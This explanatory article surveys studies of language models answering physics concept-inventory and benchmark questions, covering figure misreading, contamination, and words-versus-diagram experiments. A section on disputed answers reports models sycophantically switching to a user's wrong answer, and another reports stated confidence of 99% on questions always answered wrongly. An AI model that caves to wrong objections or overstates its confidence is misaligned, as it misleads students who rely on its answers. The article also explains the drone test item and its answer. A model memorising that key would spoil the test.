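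GPT-4o misstated a law or drew a wrong conclusion from it in 14% of the replies. These are reasoning errors, like the claim in the motion-graph test that an object with constant velocity is accelerating.

The most common mistake, in roughly 47% of the replies, was to describe the figure correctly and state the right rule, but then misapply it. For example, one question asks for the direction of the electric field at a point near a positive and a negative charge. The solver has to add the two charges' contributions, one pointing away from the positive charge and one pointing towards the negative charge. GPT-4o described the positions correctly and stated that the contributions add, but got the direction of the negative charge's contribution wrong.

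Polverini and colleagues call this a difficulty with "spatial coordination". It differs from a coordination error because the model makes the mistake in its working, before it chooses an option. The later coding scheme of Tufino and colleagues has no separate category for it and would count it as a reasoning error, so the two studies' rates of reasoning error are not comparable. The percentages for electricity and magnetism also can't be compared with the 85% from the motion graphs because they come from the hardest questions and include replies with correct answers.

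### The right-hand rule and other three-dimensional tasks

A magnetic field pushes a moving charge at right angles to both the charge's motion and the field. To find the direction of the force on a positive charge, students point the fingers of their right hand along the velocity and curl them towards the field, and their thumb then points along the force. Seven questions on the test require this rule or a related one, and GPT-4o averaged 35% on them.

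GPT-4o stated the right-hand rule far more reliably than it applied it. When it gave the rule for the force on a charge or a current, it was correct 95% of the time, but it misapplied the correct rule in 70% of cases. For the field around a straight wire, the figures were 95% and 68%. In one reply, GPT-4o described the fingers pointing right, the thumb pointing up and the fingers curling out of the page. On a right hand they would curl into the page, so the reply describes a left hand.

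Polverini and colleagues point out that people usually solve right-hand-rule problems by holding up a hand and looking at it, whereas GPT-4o had only a verbal description of a hand to work from. It did fairly well when a current loop lay flat on the page, and worse when the figure showed the loop in perspective. It also matched the parts of the hand to different quantities in different runs. Most of these versions were valid, but a student who asked twice could get two different rules.

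Evidence on newer models is mixed. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, marked full written solutions to 15 university-level questions that each depended on a diagram. From tests in November and December 2025, they concluded that recent models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had overcome earlier problems with spatial geometry. But Tufino and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models a few weeks later and found that most errors were visual, especially on drawings of sloping planes and moving reference frames. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off in their main test, which may explain some of its errors, but Gemini 3 Pro had reasoning on and still scored only 33% on a question about water in a container sliding down a rough slope. Fifteen questions are too few to show that the problem is solved, and Tufino and colleagues' drawings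 may be unusually hard to read.

### Right answers with wrong explanations, and the reverse

A false negative, the opposite of a false positive, is a wrong answer with sound reasoning. Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, looked for both in GPT-4's answers to the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). They uploaded images of the 30 questions and ran each one 40 times. GPT-4 answered 686 of the 1,200 runs correctly, or 57%, far below the 83% and 93% it had scored when researchers described the figures in words.

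Aldazharova and colleagues found only one false positive, a correct answer with a faulty explanation. In the question, a woman pushes a box across a floor at constant speed and then doubles her force. GPT-4 correctly answered that the box keeps speeding up, but it explained that doubling the force doubles the acceleration. It had ignored friction, which balanced the original push and made the initial acceleration zero.

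False negatives were far more common and occurred on 14 questions. In all 40 runs of the question about the ball whose string breaks, GPT-4 wrote that the ball would leave along the tangent but chose a wrong path. The exact totals are uncertain because the paper counts all 40 answers as false negatives but elsewhere gives 30 as the most for any question.

A bigger problem with calling these explanations "reasoning" is that many of the replies Aldazharova and colleagues quote give the answer letter first and explain it afterwards. A model produces its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the letter cannot have led to it. In one reply, GPT-4 chose the option that adds two perpendicular speeds, then used Pythagoras' theorem and explained why simple addition was wrong. The false negatives show that GPT-4 could write correct physics next to a wrong choice, but not that it worked the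 problem out correctly and made a mistake at the last step.

In the motion-graph test, by contrast, 52% of ChatGPT's correct answers came with a misreading, faulty reasoning or both. Much of the difference from Aldazharova and colleagues' single case must come from what the coders counted, since Polverini and Gregorcic included any wrong description of a graph, even a harmless one. Tufino and colleagues describe a harmless misreading in which Gemini 3 Flash got one figure wrong in 23 of 30 runs but still answered correctly in all 30, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options.

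Other false positives would mislead a student. In one reply about the water in the sliding container, GPT-5.2 wrote that the surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible here. It then misread the options and chose the correct one. A student who checked the letter against an answer key would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

### Whether models make the same mistakes as students

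In *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, Wheeler and Scherr (2023) argued that ChatGPT often states a principle correctly and then misapplies it in the ways students do. *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, a longer account of the work by Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, reports that the GPT-3.5 version averaged 51% on the Force Concept Inventory when the figures were described in words. It scored 88% on questions about Newton's third law but only 23% on questions about describing motion.

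In one of their examples, a hockey puck sliding at speed *v*₀ is kicked at right angles to its motion. The kick alone would give the puck speed *v*, so its new speed is √(*v*₀² + *v*²), but ChatGPT answered *v*₀ + *v*. Students also tend to add velocities as if they were ordinary numbers. In January 2023, Kortemeyer had also found beginners' errors in ChatGPT's FCI answers. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* reports one of them, the idea that an active object exerts more force than a passive one.

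GPT-4 still gave some of these explanations. Aldazharova and colleagues quote replies in which it said that the force of a racket's hit continues to act on a tennis ball in flight, a well-known misconception in mechanics called the impetus idea. GPT-4 also wrote that as a box speeds up, friction grows until the friction balances the push again.

Studies of models that read images suggest the opposite. GPT-4o often misjudged whether a marked point lay to the left or right of another, or above or below it. Polverini and colleagues, who teach physics, consider this very unlike students. In their experience, most students see a graph well enough, and those who fail don't know what to do with it. ChatGPT usually described a good method but misread the graph. They had no written explanations from students to compare with ChatGPT's.

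Scores on individual questions are firmer evidence. On six electricity-and-magnetism questions that require formal or mathematical reasoning, GPT-4o averaged 93% and students 28%. Students did better on ten others, where GPT-4o failed largely because it misread the figure or misapplied a spatial rule. GPT-4o's scores were also more extreme. It scored 100% on ten questions and 20% or below on six, while the students' averages ranged from 16% to 83%. The most common wrong answers from the models in Tufino and colleagues' study also often differed from the students'.

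The two sides mostly looked at different kinds of mistake. Wheeler and Scherr described the figures in words, so ChatGPT's errors were in the physics or in following the description. Later studies used images, and many of the models' errors came from misreading them, which students rarely do. Both findings can therefore be true, since the models' physics errors often resembled students' misconceptions but their misreadings of figures usually did not. Not all the physics errors were student-like, however. Wheeler and colleagues report that ChatGPT treated a rocket with a sideways thrust as if it were in orbit, apparently because the question resembled a more familiar type.

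This limits how useful a chatbot is to teachers as a stand-in for a struggling student. A trainee teacher who practises on one may learn to correct some real misconceptions, but will also see mistakes that pupils are unlikely to make.

### When the user disputes the answer

Dunlap and colleagues tested whether OpenAI models keep their answer, give in or improve it when a student objects to their explanation. They planted an answer and explanation in the chat history, as if the model had given them, and then had the user argue for a different option. They used every possible pair of options, ten times each, with 17 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

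Going along with the user is not always a fault, since the user may be right. Dunlap and colleagues therefore measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement, by swapping the two answers. For options *x* and *y*, they took the smaller of two rates:

- how often the model chose *y* when the planted answer was *x* and the user argued for *y*
- how often it chose *x* when the planted answer was *y* and the user argued for *x*

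The index, averaged over all pairs, is 1 if the model always agrees with the user and 0 if it never does so in both directions. The stubbornness index works the same way, but measures how often the model keeps the planted answer.

The results below are for their altered version of the FCI question about the ball on a string, which has five options.

| Model and reasoning effort | Correct when simply asked | Sycophancy | Stubbornness | Correct after the dispute |
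|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 20% |
| GPT-5-nano, high | 32.5% | 1.00 | 0 | 20% |
| o3 | 45% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 45% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 37.5% | 0 | 0.76 | 22.5% |
| GPT-5, high | 77.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 or less | 79.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano agreed with the user every time, so they ended up with the correct answer only in the 20% of trials where the user argued for it. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted only 15% of correct objections. With high reasoning effort, it accepted all of the correct objections and 13% of the wrong ones.

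The other question asks how fast a basketball is moving at the bottom of a ramp 1 metre high. For a ball that rolls from rest without slipping, the speed is √(2*gh*/(1 + *k*)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* is the ramp's height and *k* depends on how the ball's mass is distributed. A hollow ball (*k* = 2/3) reaches 3.4 m/s and a solid one (*k* = 2/5) reaches 3.7 m/s. A ball that slides without friction reaches 4.4 m/s. A basketball is hollow, so 3.4 m/s is the best answer.

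GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave that answer 2.5% of the time when simply asked, but 72% of the time after a dispute. It nearly always chose the best answer when either side had proposed it. The same model at the same setting tended to keep its answer about the picture when challenged but to correct its answer about the ramp, so its reaction to an objection on one question is a poor guide to its reaction on another.

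The study tested only two questions, one wording of the objection and one company's models, so its results may not generalize. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that planting answers creates situations that would rarely arise in a real chat, such as a strong model defending a mistake it almost never makes. The user's objection also came with a full explanation, so the results don't show what happens when a student only says that the answer looks wrong.

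### What the explanations can prove

All of this coding describes the text that a model wrote, which need not reflect how it reached its answer. Polverini and colleagues call the step-by-step replies a window into the model's processing. Tufino and colleagues are more cautious and use "visual error" to mean only that the written description is wrong, not that the model's perceptual mechanisms failed. Their prompt required a description first, then the physics and then the answer letter, to avoid explanations written after the choice. But the Gemini models ran with reasoning on, so they generated intermediate steps before the reply that the coders read, and that reply could omit or rearrange those steps.

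A better test of the coding is to change the task and see whether the answers change as expected. The coders attributed ChatGPT's errors on the lift question to misreading the graph, and its score rose from 10% to 100% when it no longer had to read the graph. This result doesn't depend on whether the original explanations were faithful, but it comes from a single question.

Tufino and colleagues' rerun of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on provides another check. Its score rose from 60% to 100% on the question about a pendulum in free fall and from 43% to 97% on one about orbital motion. Its earlier errors on both had been in the physics. Its score stayed near zero on the question about the drone and the boat, where the coders had found a visual error in all 30 replies. GPT-5.2 had described the drone as flying partly along the river instead of straight across, and had then done the physics correctly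 for that path.

Tufino and colleagues conclude that more reasoning corrects wrong physics but not purely visual errors, though the claim about visual errors has weaker support. GPT-5.2's errors on a question about liquid on a frictionless slope were also mainly visual, yet its score rose from 7% to 90% at the highest reasoning setting. More reasoning also helped GPT-5 choose the right arrow for the ball on the string.

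## Tests the models could not have seen before

A model may also score well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data. This problem, called contamination, could affect most of the results above. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI) was published in 1992, and Tufino and colleagues point out that its questions and answer key are available online. A high score on it may therefore come partly from memorization.

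### Did the models memorise the inventories?

Kortemeyer suspected memorisation as soon as ChatGPT scored 60% on the FCI in January 2023. *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* tested this on only one question, the last, by changing its scenario and reordering the answer options. ChatGPT's answer did not change, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the question's wording or the answer's letter.

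West looked for the FCI in the training data instead. OpenAI keeps the details of that data secret, but much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose coverage anyone can check. West found that the archive did not cover the handful of sites most likely to hold FCI solutions, typically because they charge for access. This makes it less likely that the models of early 2023 had memorised the solutions. It is weaker evidence about later models, which may have had other training data.

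Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule out contamination in their study of 54 inventories, but they gave two reasons to doubt that it mattered much. Obscure inventories are less likely than the FCI to be in the training data. Researchers also usually publish the answer key separately from the questions, so a model is unlikely to learn which answer belongs to which question.

*QuantumBench* (2025), a set of quantum physics problems based on public course materials, similarly argues against memorisation on the grounds that most of its sources keep problems and solutions in separate files. It also cites the models' similar scores on a Japanese version, but this evidence is inconclusive because a model that had learned a solution in English might be able to use it in Japanese.

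The separation of the FCI's questions from its answers has become less reassuring over time. Kortemeyer's 2023 paper printed all 30 of ChatGPT's answer letters and discussed ten of the wrong ones. Users can also leak a test by pasting it into a chatbot, since companies may train on conversations. Kortemeyer and colleagues avoided this by using a university contract that barred the provider from training on their data.

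GPT-4o doesn't seem to have memorised the answer key. It did slightly worse on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), the best-known inventory, than on the average inventory in English. When asked which path a ball takes after its string breaks, it nearly always chose the same wrong answer. It could still have remembered some of the other answers.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined contamination in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A search for matching text flagged 13.8% of 513 questions as contaminated, and the estimated benefit to models was 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. When 100 questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7 points, perhaps partly because indirect wording is harder to follow. A third method, which checked the models'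 responses for signs of memorisation, flagged 72.5% of cases, so estimates of how common contamination is depend heavily on the method.

An effect of 7 points would not turn a poor FCI score into a good one, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. The effect may be a different size for physics inventories than for MMLU.

### An unpublished inventory

The most direct way to rule out memorisation is to use questions that have never been public. Tufino and colleagues did this with the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, a 21-question test developed at the University of Trento. It covers Galilean relativity, which describes how motion at everyday speeds looks to moving observers. Some questions involve accelerating observers or objects in free fall. *A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics* (Zamboni,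 Marzari and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's development.

Tufino and colleagues tested three models on an inventory between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026. Neither the questions nor the answer key had appeared online by then, and the paper introducing the inventory came out after the models' training data ended. The researchers had access to the inventory because three of the five had helped develop it.

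The researchers sent each model a screenshot of each question 30 times and collected 1,890 replies in total. They coded every reply, including the correct ones, for visual, reasoning and coordination errors, using a scheme adapted from earlier work on electricity and magnetism. Two people independently coded 180 of GPT-5.2's replies and agreed on 538 of 540 judgements. One person coded the rest, so no second coder checked the Gemini replies.

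| Model or group | Reasoning mode | Average score | Questions always right | Questions below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | on | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | on | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| 267 students | – | 62% | – | 7 |

The students took the test in Italian after being taught the subject. All three models beat their average, even GPT-5.2 with reasoning off.

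These scores show that a model can do well on an inventory it has not seen. However, the physics is standard textbook material, and Tufino and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with similar problems may have helped. The inventory tests whether a model can apply familiar physics to new questions, and these models did so on most of them.

The results can't show how much memorization contributes to scores on older tests. GPT-5.2 scored 86% on the FCI, about the same as its score on the new test with reasoning on and 13 points above its score with reasoning off. But the reasoning setting for the FCI result was not reported, and the two tests differ in physics, figures and difficulty. A fair comparison would need old and new questions that are equally hard for a model that has seen neither.

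The inventory's questions are also too easy to show differences between the best models. PhysPort's *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)* reports that the inventory has too few hard questions to distinguish top students. Gemini 3 Flash lost marks on only four of the 21 questions.

### The drone and the boat

GPT-5.2 did worst on question 4. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat moving along the river at constant speed. A drone then flies at constant speed from point P to point Q on the opposite bank. The task is to compare the drone's speed in Alice's frame of reference with its speed in Roberto's. The options are that its speed in Alice's frame is greater, equal, less, or impossible to determine without knowing the speeds.

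Roberto is not moving, so he sees the drone fly straight across the river. The drone's velocity as seen by Alice is its velocity minus the boat's, so she sees it move across the river and also backwards along it at the boat's speed. These two motions are at right angles, so if the drone's speed is *v* and the boat's is *u*, Alice sees the drone move at √(*v*² + *u*²). For example, if the drone flies at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s, she sees the drone move at √(16 + 9) = 5 m/s. This speed is greater than *v* whenever the boat is moving, so the correct answer is "greater", and no numbers are needed to reach it.

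The problem text states only that the drone flies to the opposite bank. The solver has to learn from the figure that the drone flies straight across, but the river is drawn in perspective, so the line from P to Q looks diagonal. GPT-5.2 treated the line as actually diagonal and concluded that the drone was flying partly in the boat's direction.

For a drone that really flew diagonally, the answer would depend on the speeds. Suppose it moves at 5 m/s, with components of 4 m/s across the river and 3 m/s along it in the boat's direction.

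| Boat's speed | Drone's speed along the river, seen from the boat | Drone's total speed, seen from the boat | Compared with 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 0 | 4 m/s | less |
| 6 m/s | 3 m/s backwards | 5 m/s | equal |
| 8 m/s | 5 m/s backwards | 6.4 m/s | greater |

"Impossible to determine" is therefore the right answer to the question as GPT-5.2 misread it, and GPT-5.2 chose this option in all 30 runs.

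Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in 12 of its 30 runs. It chose "impossible to determine" in another 12 and "less" in the remaining six. The "less" answers also came from misreading the line, and in four of them Gemini 3 Pro added the assumption that boats are generally slower than drones. Gemini 3 Flash got the question right in 28 runs.

### Which errors reasoning mode repaired

The table below shows how many of GPT-5.2's 30 runs were wrong on each of seven questions at each reasoning setting. It classifies the questions by the main type of error when reasoning was off.

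| Question | Main type of error | Reasoning off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in an object's own frame (1) | reasoning | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Pendulum in free fall (17) | reasoning | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Orbital motion (21) | reasoning | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope (15) | visual | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Question 20 | visual | 27 | 11 | 15 |
| Liquid on a rough slope (16) | visual | 29 | 23 | 26 |
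| Drone and boat (4) | visual | 30 | 28 | 26 |

At the high setting, reasoning mode cut wrong answers from 35 to 4 on the three questions with reasoning errors. On the four with visual errors, it cut them by about two-fifths, from 114 to 70. More than half of the improvement on the visual questions came from the one about the frictionless slope, where wrong answers fell from 28 to 3.

If a misreading leads to an impossible result after a long calculation, the model might then describe the figure differently. Misreading the drone question, however, leads to a sensible answer that is among the options. This explanation is untested, because the coding covered only the replies GPT-5.2 gave with reasoning off. The errors that remained at the higher settings may not all have been visual.

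Tufino and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning can make a model do worse, since some scores were lower at the high setting than at medium. The evidence is weak. The number of correct runs fell from 19 to 15 on question 20 and from 7 to 4 on the rough slope, but differences of this size can easily arise by chance in 30 runs. On question 21, which they give as one of the clearest examples, the difference was a single run.

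### Why wrong answers gathered on one option

When GPT-5.2 failed a question, it usually chose the same wrong option each time. All 28 of its wrong answers about the frictionless slope were the same, as were all 17 about orbital motion. Gemini 3 Pro got question 20 wrong in 26 runs and chose the same option every time. GPT-5.2 was less consistent on the rough slope, where it chose its most common wrong option in 21 of 29 failures.

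The drone question suggests why this happens. The model receives the same image in every run, so it may well misread the image the same way each time. If it then applies the physics correctly, it will reach the same wrong option. The random choice of words affects how the model phrases its explanation but may not change how it reads the figure.

A physics error can also lead a model to choose the same wrong option repeatedly. In the pendulum question, a weight on a rigid rod swings while the whole apparatus falls freely. To an observer falling with it, gravity seems to vanish, and the weight moves in a circle at constant speed because the rod keeps pulling it inwards. In 12 runs, GPT-5.2 gave an explanation in which the rod could not provide this pull, so the weight would move in a straight line. It then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest description.

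Tufino and colleagues used Shannon entropy to compare how much the models' and students' answers varied. Entropy is zero if every answer to a question is the same and rises as the answers become more evenly spread. The models' answers varied significantly less than the students' (*p* < 0.005 for each model).

This test doesn't reliably show whether the models' errors are unusually concentrated. A question that a model always answers correctly also has zero entropy, so a higher score by itself reduces the spread. The researchers also note that they compared 30 runs of one model with single answers from 267 different people. Individual students might be just as consistent if they could be asked the same question 30 times without remembering it.

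GPT-5.2 with reasoning off made at least one error on 11 questions, and its most common wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong answer on four of them. Random choice would produce about three matches if each question had four wrong options. There were no matches on the six questions where GPT-5.2 failed most often. Knowing which mistakes students usually make would therefore have given a teacher little help in predicting GPT-5.2's.

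### Wording, settings and a withdrawn model

One of GPT-5.2's failures depended on a single word. Question 1 asks about an object's acceleration in a frame of reference fixed to the object. The acceleration is zero, because an object never moves relative to itself. The first English translation called the frame "comoving", and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in one of 30 runs. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", the model answered correctly in 24. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word.

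In the original wording, GPT-5.2 often took "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the object's velocity only for an instant, so that the object can accelerate relative to it. The word can have this meaning in special relativity. The published average of 73% uses the new wording, and with the original it would be about 70%. The researchers looked for a translation problem because students did well on this question and GPT-5.2 did not. Similar problems may have gone unnoticed on questions where the result looked less strange.

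The main comparison also put GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage, because only the Gemini models had reasoning turned on. The study did not include Anthropic's Claude models or Microsoft Copilot.

Even the comparison between the two Gemini models depends on a few questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller and cheaper one, scored eight points more than Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly half of that difference came from question 20, which Flash got right in 28 runs and Pro in four. The gap also depends on how question 21 is scored, because it has two acceptable answers and Pro always chose the second. In their supplementary tables, Tufino and colleagues accept only the first, which lowers Pro's average from 89% to 84%.

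Exact repetition of the study is no longer possible. Google released the tested version of Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and withdrew it on 9 March 2026, less than four months later. When the researchers wanted to repeat the test at Google's recommended temperature of 1.0, they had to use its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a medium reasoning setting. The results on the questions that Gemini 3 Pro had found hardest changed a great deal:

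| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question 20 | 13% | 100% |
| Liquid on a rough slope | 33% | 53% |
| Drone and boat | 40% | 17% |

The model, the temperature and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so these results don't show which change mattered. But a teacher who had learned which questions Gemini 3 Pro failed would have had to work that out again for its successor.

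The inventory is no longer unseen. PhysPort now lists it, although only high-school and college teachers can download it. The August 2026 article by Tufino and colleagues is free to read and contains the answer key to all 21 questions and the full drone question with an explanation of the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same problem for a set of unpublished mathematics questions, which may enter training data over time. If a later model gets the drone question right, the reason may be that its training data included the article rather than that it learned to read the figure.

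### Old questions in new settings

Researchers can also check for memorisation by rewriting well-known questions as isomorphic ones, which test the same physics in a different setting. For example, a question about a truck hitting a car could become one about two skaters colliding. If a model does much worse on the new version, it may have been relying on memory of the original.

Such questions are also useful for testing students. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (Liu, Murch and colleagues, 2026) uses AI to write large sets of them, so that students can take a test at different times and more than once. For problems that involve calculation, changing the numbers may be enough. *ABench-Physics* (2025) does this automatically for 100 problems and concludes that the models it tested relied partly on memorisation. Most inventory questions contain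 no numbers, so someone has to change the scenario instead.

Reid and Galloway wrote isomorphic versions of five FCI questions (1, 13, 25, 29 and 30). Galloway presented the work in May 2026 at the annual gathering of SUPA, an alliance of Scottish university physics departments. The pair chose questions that make sense on their own and have no figure, so a misread diagram could not explain a difference between the two versions. A drop in accuracy would also be easy to see on these questions, because GPT-4o had correctly answered all ten FCI questions that have no figure in the test by Gao and colleagues.

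Reid and Galloway conclude that chatbots are now almost flawless on basic introductory physics and that newer models generally do better than older ones. They do not say in their conclusions whether GPT's knowledge of the FCI raised its score. Five questions would be too few to settle this, because each one is worth 20 percentage points.

A drop on a rewritten question would not prove memorisation either, because the new wording alone could lower the score. On the relativity inventory, which GPT-5.2 had never seen, changing "comoving" to "attached" raised its score on one question from 3% to 80%, and a new scenario changes many words at once. To separate memory from sensitivity to wording, researchers would need to test several new versions of each question and rewrite some unpublished questions in the same way for comparison.

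### Stated confidence and correctness

Reid and Galloway also compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy and found that the two did not match. A model sometimes reported 99% confidence on questions where 0% of its answers were correct. Students therefore can't rely on stated confidence alone to decide which answers to ignore, although this finding doesn't show how often high confidence is misleading.

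Stated confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Studies outside physics have found that language models are overconfident by this standard, but their results differ on whether more confident answers are more often correct. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), which tested models on questions about software development, found that they were for every model, although all the models overestimated their accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, found that confidence was largely unrelated to correctness.

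The second study also found that models assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared as the user's but as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's. A student might therefore get a more critical opinion of a chatbot's answer by presenting it as their own in a new chat, though neither study tested this with physics questions.

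*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It traced much of the excess confidence to a small group of components inside the models that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration, but ordinary chatbot users cannot do this. The paper suggests that the training that turns a language model into a chatbot may increase overconfidence, but it studied only models that had already had this training.

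Users can ask the same question several times in separate chats. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 gave the same answer in all 30 runs on 11 of the 21 relativity questions. It was right on ten of these and wrong on the one about the drone and the boat.

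## Experiments that move the same information from words into pictures

GPT-4o scored 81% on inventory questions without a figure and 49% on those that need one, but these were two different sets of questions. A better experiment keeps the question the same and changes only whether the information is given in words or in a picture.

For example, in a circuit where a 6-volt battery powers a 2-ohm lamp and a 4-ohm heater connected in series, the voltage across the lamp is 6 × 2/(2 + 4) = 2 volts. A researcher can describe the circuit in a sentence or draw it with the values beside the symbols. The physics and the answer are the same either way. If a model reliably solves the written version but fails the drawn one, the difficulty of the physics can't be the reason. It may, for instance, have swapped the two resistances when reading the diagram, in which case the same correct formula gives 4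 volts.

Researchers gave ChatGPT the lift question first as a graph and then in words, but that experiment used only one item. Two benchmarks include the same kind of comparison for many more problems.

The design has its own weaknesses. Whoever describes a figure in words does part of the solver's work, as in the early FCI studies. Some answers will also change between runs even when the question stays the same.

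### Problems that need the figure and problems that don't

*SEEPHYS* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,000 physics problems with figures, ranging from middle-school exercises to doctoral qualifying exams. Physicists judged that 75% of the problems needed the figure and that the text of the other 25% contained all the necessary information. The problems are open-answer rather than multiple-choice, which makes lucky guesses unlikely.

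The models received each problem in four forms: with its figure, with a written caption in place of the figure, with neither, and as a single picture containing both the text and the figure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models from 2024 and 2025.

| Problems | Model | Text and figure | Text and caption | Text only | One picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure needed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 21.0 |
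| Figure needed | o4-mini | 46.5 | 40.5 | 29.9 | 35.7 |
| Figure needed | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 15.9 | 10.1 | 12.7 |
| Figure not needed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 64.4 | 68.6 | 39.6 |
| Figure not needed | o4-mini | 68.4 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 58.4 |
| Figure not needed | GPT-4o | 36.4 | 40.0 | 35.4 | 24.0 |

The figures clearly helped the models. Without them, o4-mini's score fell by about 17 points on the problems that physicists had judged to need a figure, and by only 2 on the others. But it still solved 30% of the problems judged to need one. Perhaps the text was often enough to identify a standard set-up, such as a block on a slope, or the physicists were too quick to call a figure essential. Some problems may also have been in the training data, although Xiang and colleagues tried to remove those whose answers GPT-4o could find by searching the web.

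According to the paper, even an unneeded figure usually helps, but the evidence is uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54% with a figure it did not need and 24% without it, while o4-mini's score barely changed and GPT-4.1 did slightly better without the figure.

o4-mini wrote the captions, so the results don't show how much the models lose by reading a figure themselves. A caption that omits or misreports a detail handicaps every model that relies on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nine points lower with these captions than with the figures. But in *PhysUniBench* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,304 undergraduate problems, the same model improved with captions by GPT-4o, which is generally a weaker reader of figures. Wang and colleagues conclude that image understanding is a bottleneck. They recognise that GPT-4o's captions may have contained hints about the solution, but even short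 captions helped. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with o4-mini's captions but better with GPT-4o's, a model-written caption is a poor substitute for a description that a person has checked.

### Four versions of the same problem

The follow-up, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, used people to prepare the versions. Ten annotators with engineering training rewrote 1,000 problems and redrew the figures, keeping the physical system, the solution and the answer the same across four levels:

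- **Level 1** gives everything in words.
- **Level 2** moves the structure into a figure, such as the way the parts of a circuit connect, but leaves the values in the text.
- **Level 3** also moves the labels and values into the figure.
- **Level 4** is a single image, with the figure and the question in handwriting.

In the example above, Level 2 would show a battery, a lamp and a heater in a loop, while the text would still give the values of 6 volts, 2 ohms and 4 ohms. At Level 3, the model would have to find each number in the drawing and match it to the right component.

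Xiang and colleagues published the results in May 2026. They tested 15 models, some on only 200 of the problems to save money. One hundred Chinese high-school students worked on the same 200 problems.

| | Problems | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Right at all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
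| GPT-5.4 | 800 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| Average of 15 models | – | 49.2% | 46.1% | 38.7% | 35.8% | 21.4% |
| Students | 200 | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

On average, the models lost 13 points between Level 1 and Level 4. The students gained two, so the pictures did not make the problems harder for them. The students also had the most consistent results. They solved fewer problems in words than the three leading models, but they more often solved the same problem at all four levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only two points behind them on that measure.

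Average scores fell most, by 7.4 points, at Level 3, when the values moved into the figure. They fell by 3.0 points when the structure moved and by 2.9 when the question itself moved. The average for structure includes an unusual result from Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model that scored 30% in words and 48% with a figure. Excluding that result, the loss from moving the structure rises to about 4.5 points, still well below the loss from moving the values.

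The average also hides differences between companies' models. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 10 points when the question was handwritten, about as much as it lost when the values moved. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, lost 15 points at the handwriting step, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none.

In one published failure at Level 3, a charged particle enters a magnetic field that fills a strip of width *d*, and the model has to find the particle's speed. Inside the field the particle moves along a circle of radius *r* = *mv*/(*qB*), where *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *q* its charge and *B* the strength of the field. The particle turns through 60° before it leaves, so *d* = *r* sin 60° and *v* = 2*qBd*/(√3*m*). The model read the number correctly and used the right law, but it took the 60° to be the angle between the particle's path and the edge of the strip, which would mean that the particle had turned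 through only 30°. It therefore used *d* = *r* sin 30° and got *v* = 2*qBd*/*m*, which is about 1.7 times too large.

### How many solved problems the models lost

A model can fail at Level 4 because it doesn't know the physics. To exclude such cases, Xiang and colleagues looked only at the problems each model had solved in words. GPT-5.4 still solved 64.8% of its set at Level 4, Claude Opus 4.7 57.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.5%.

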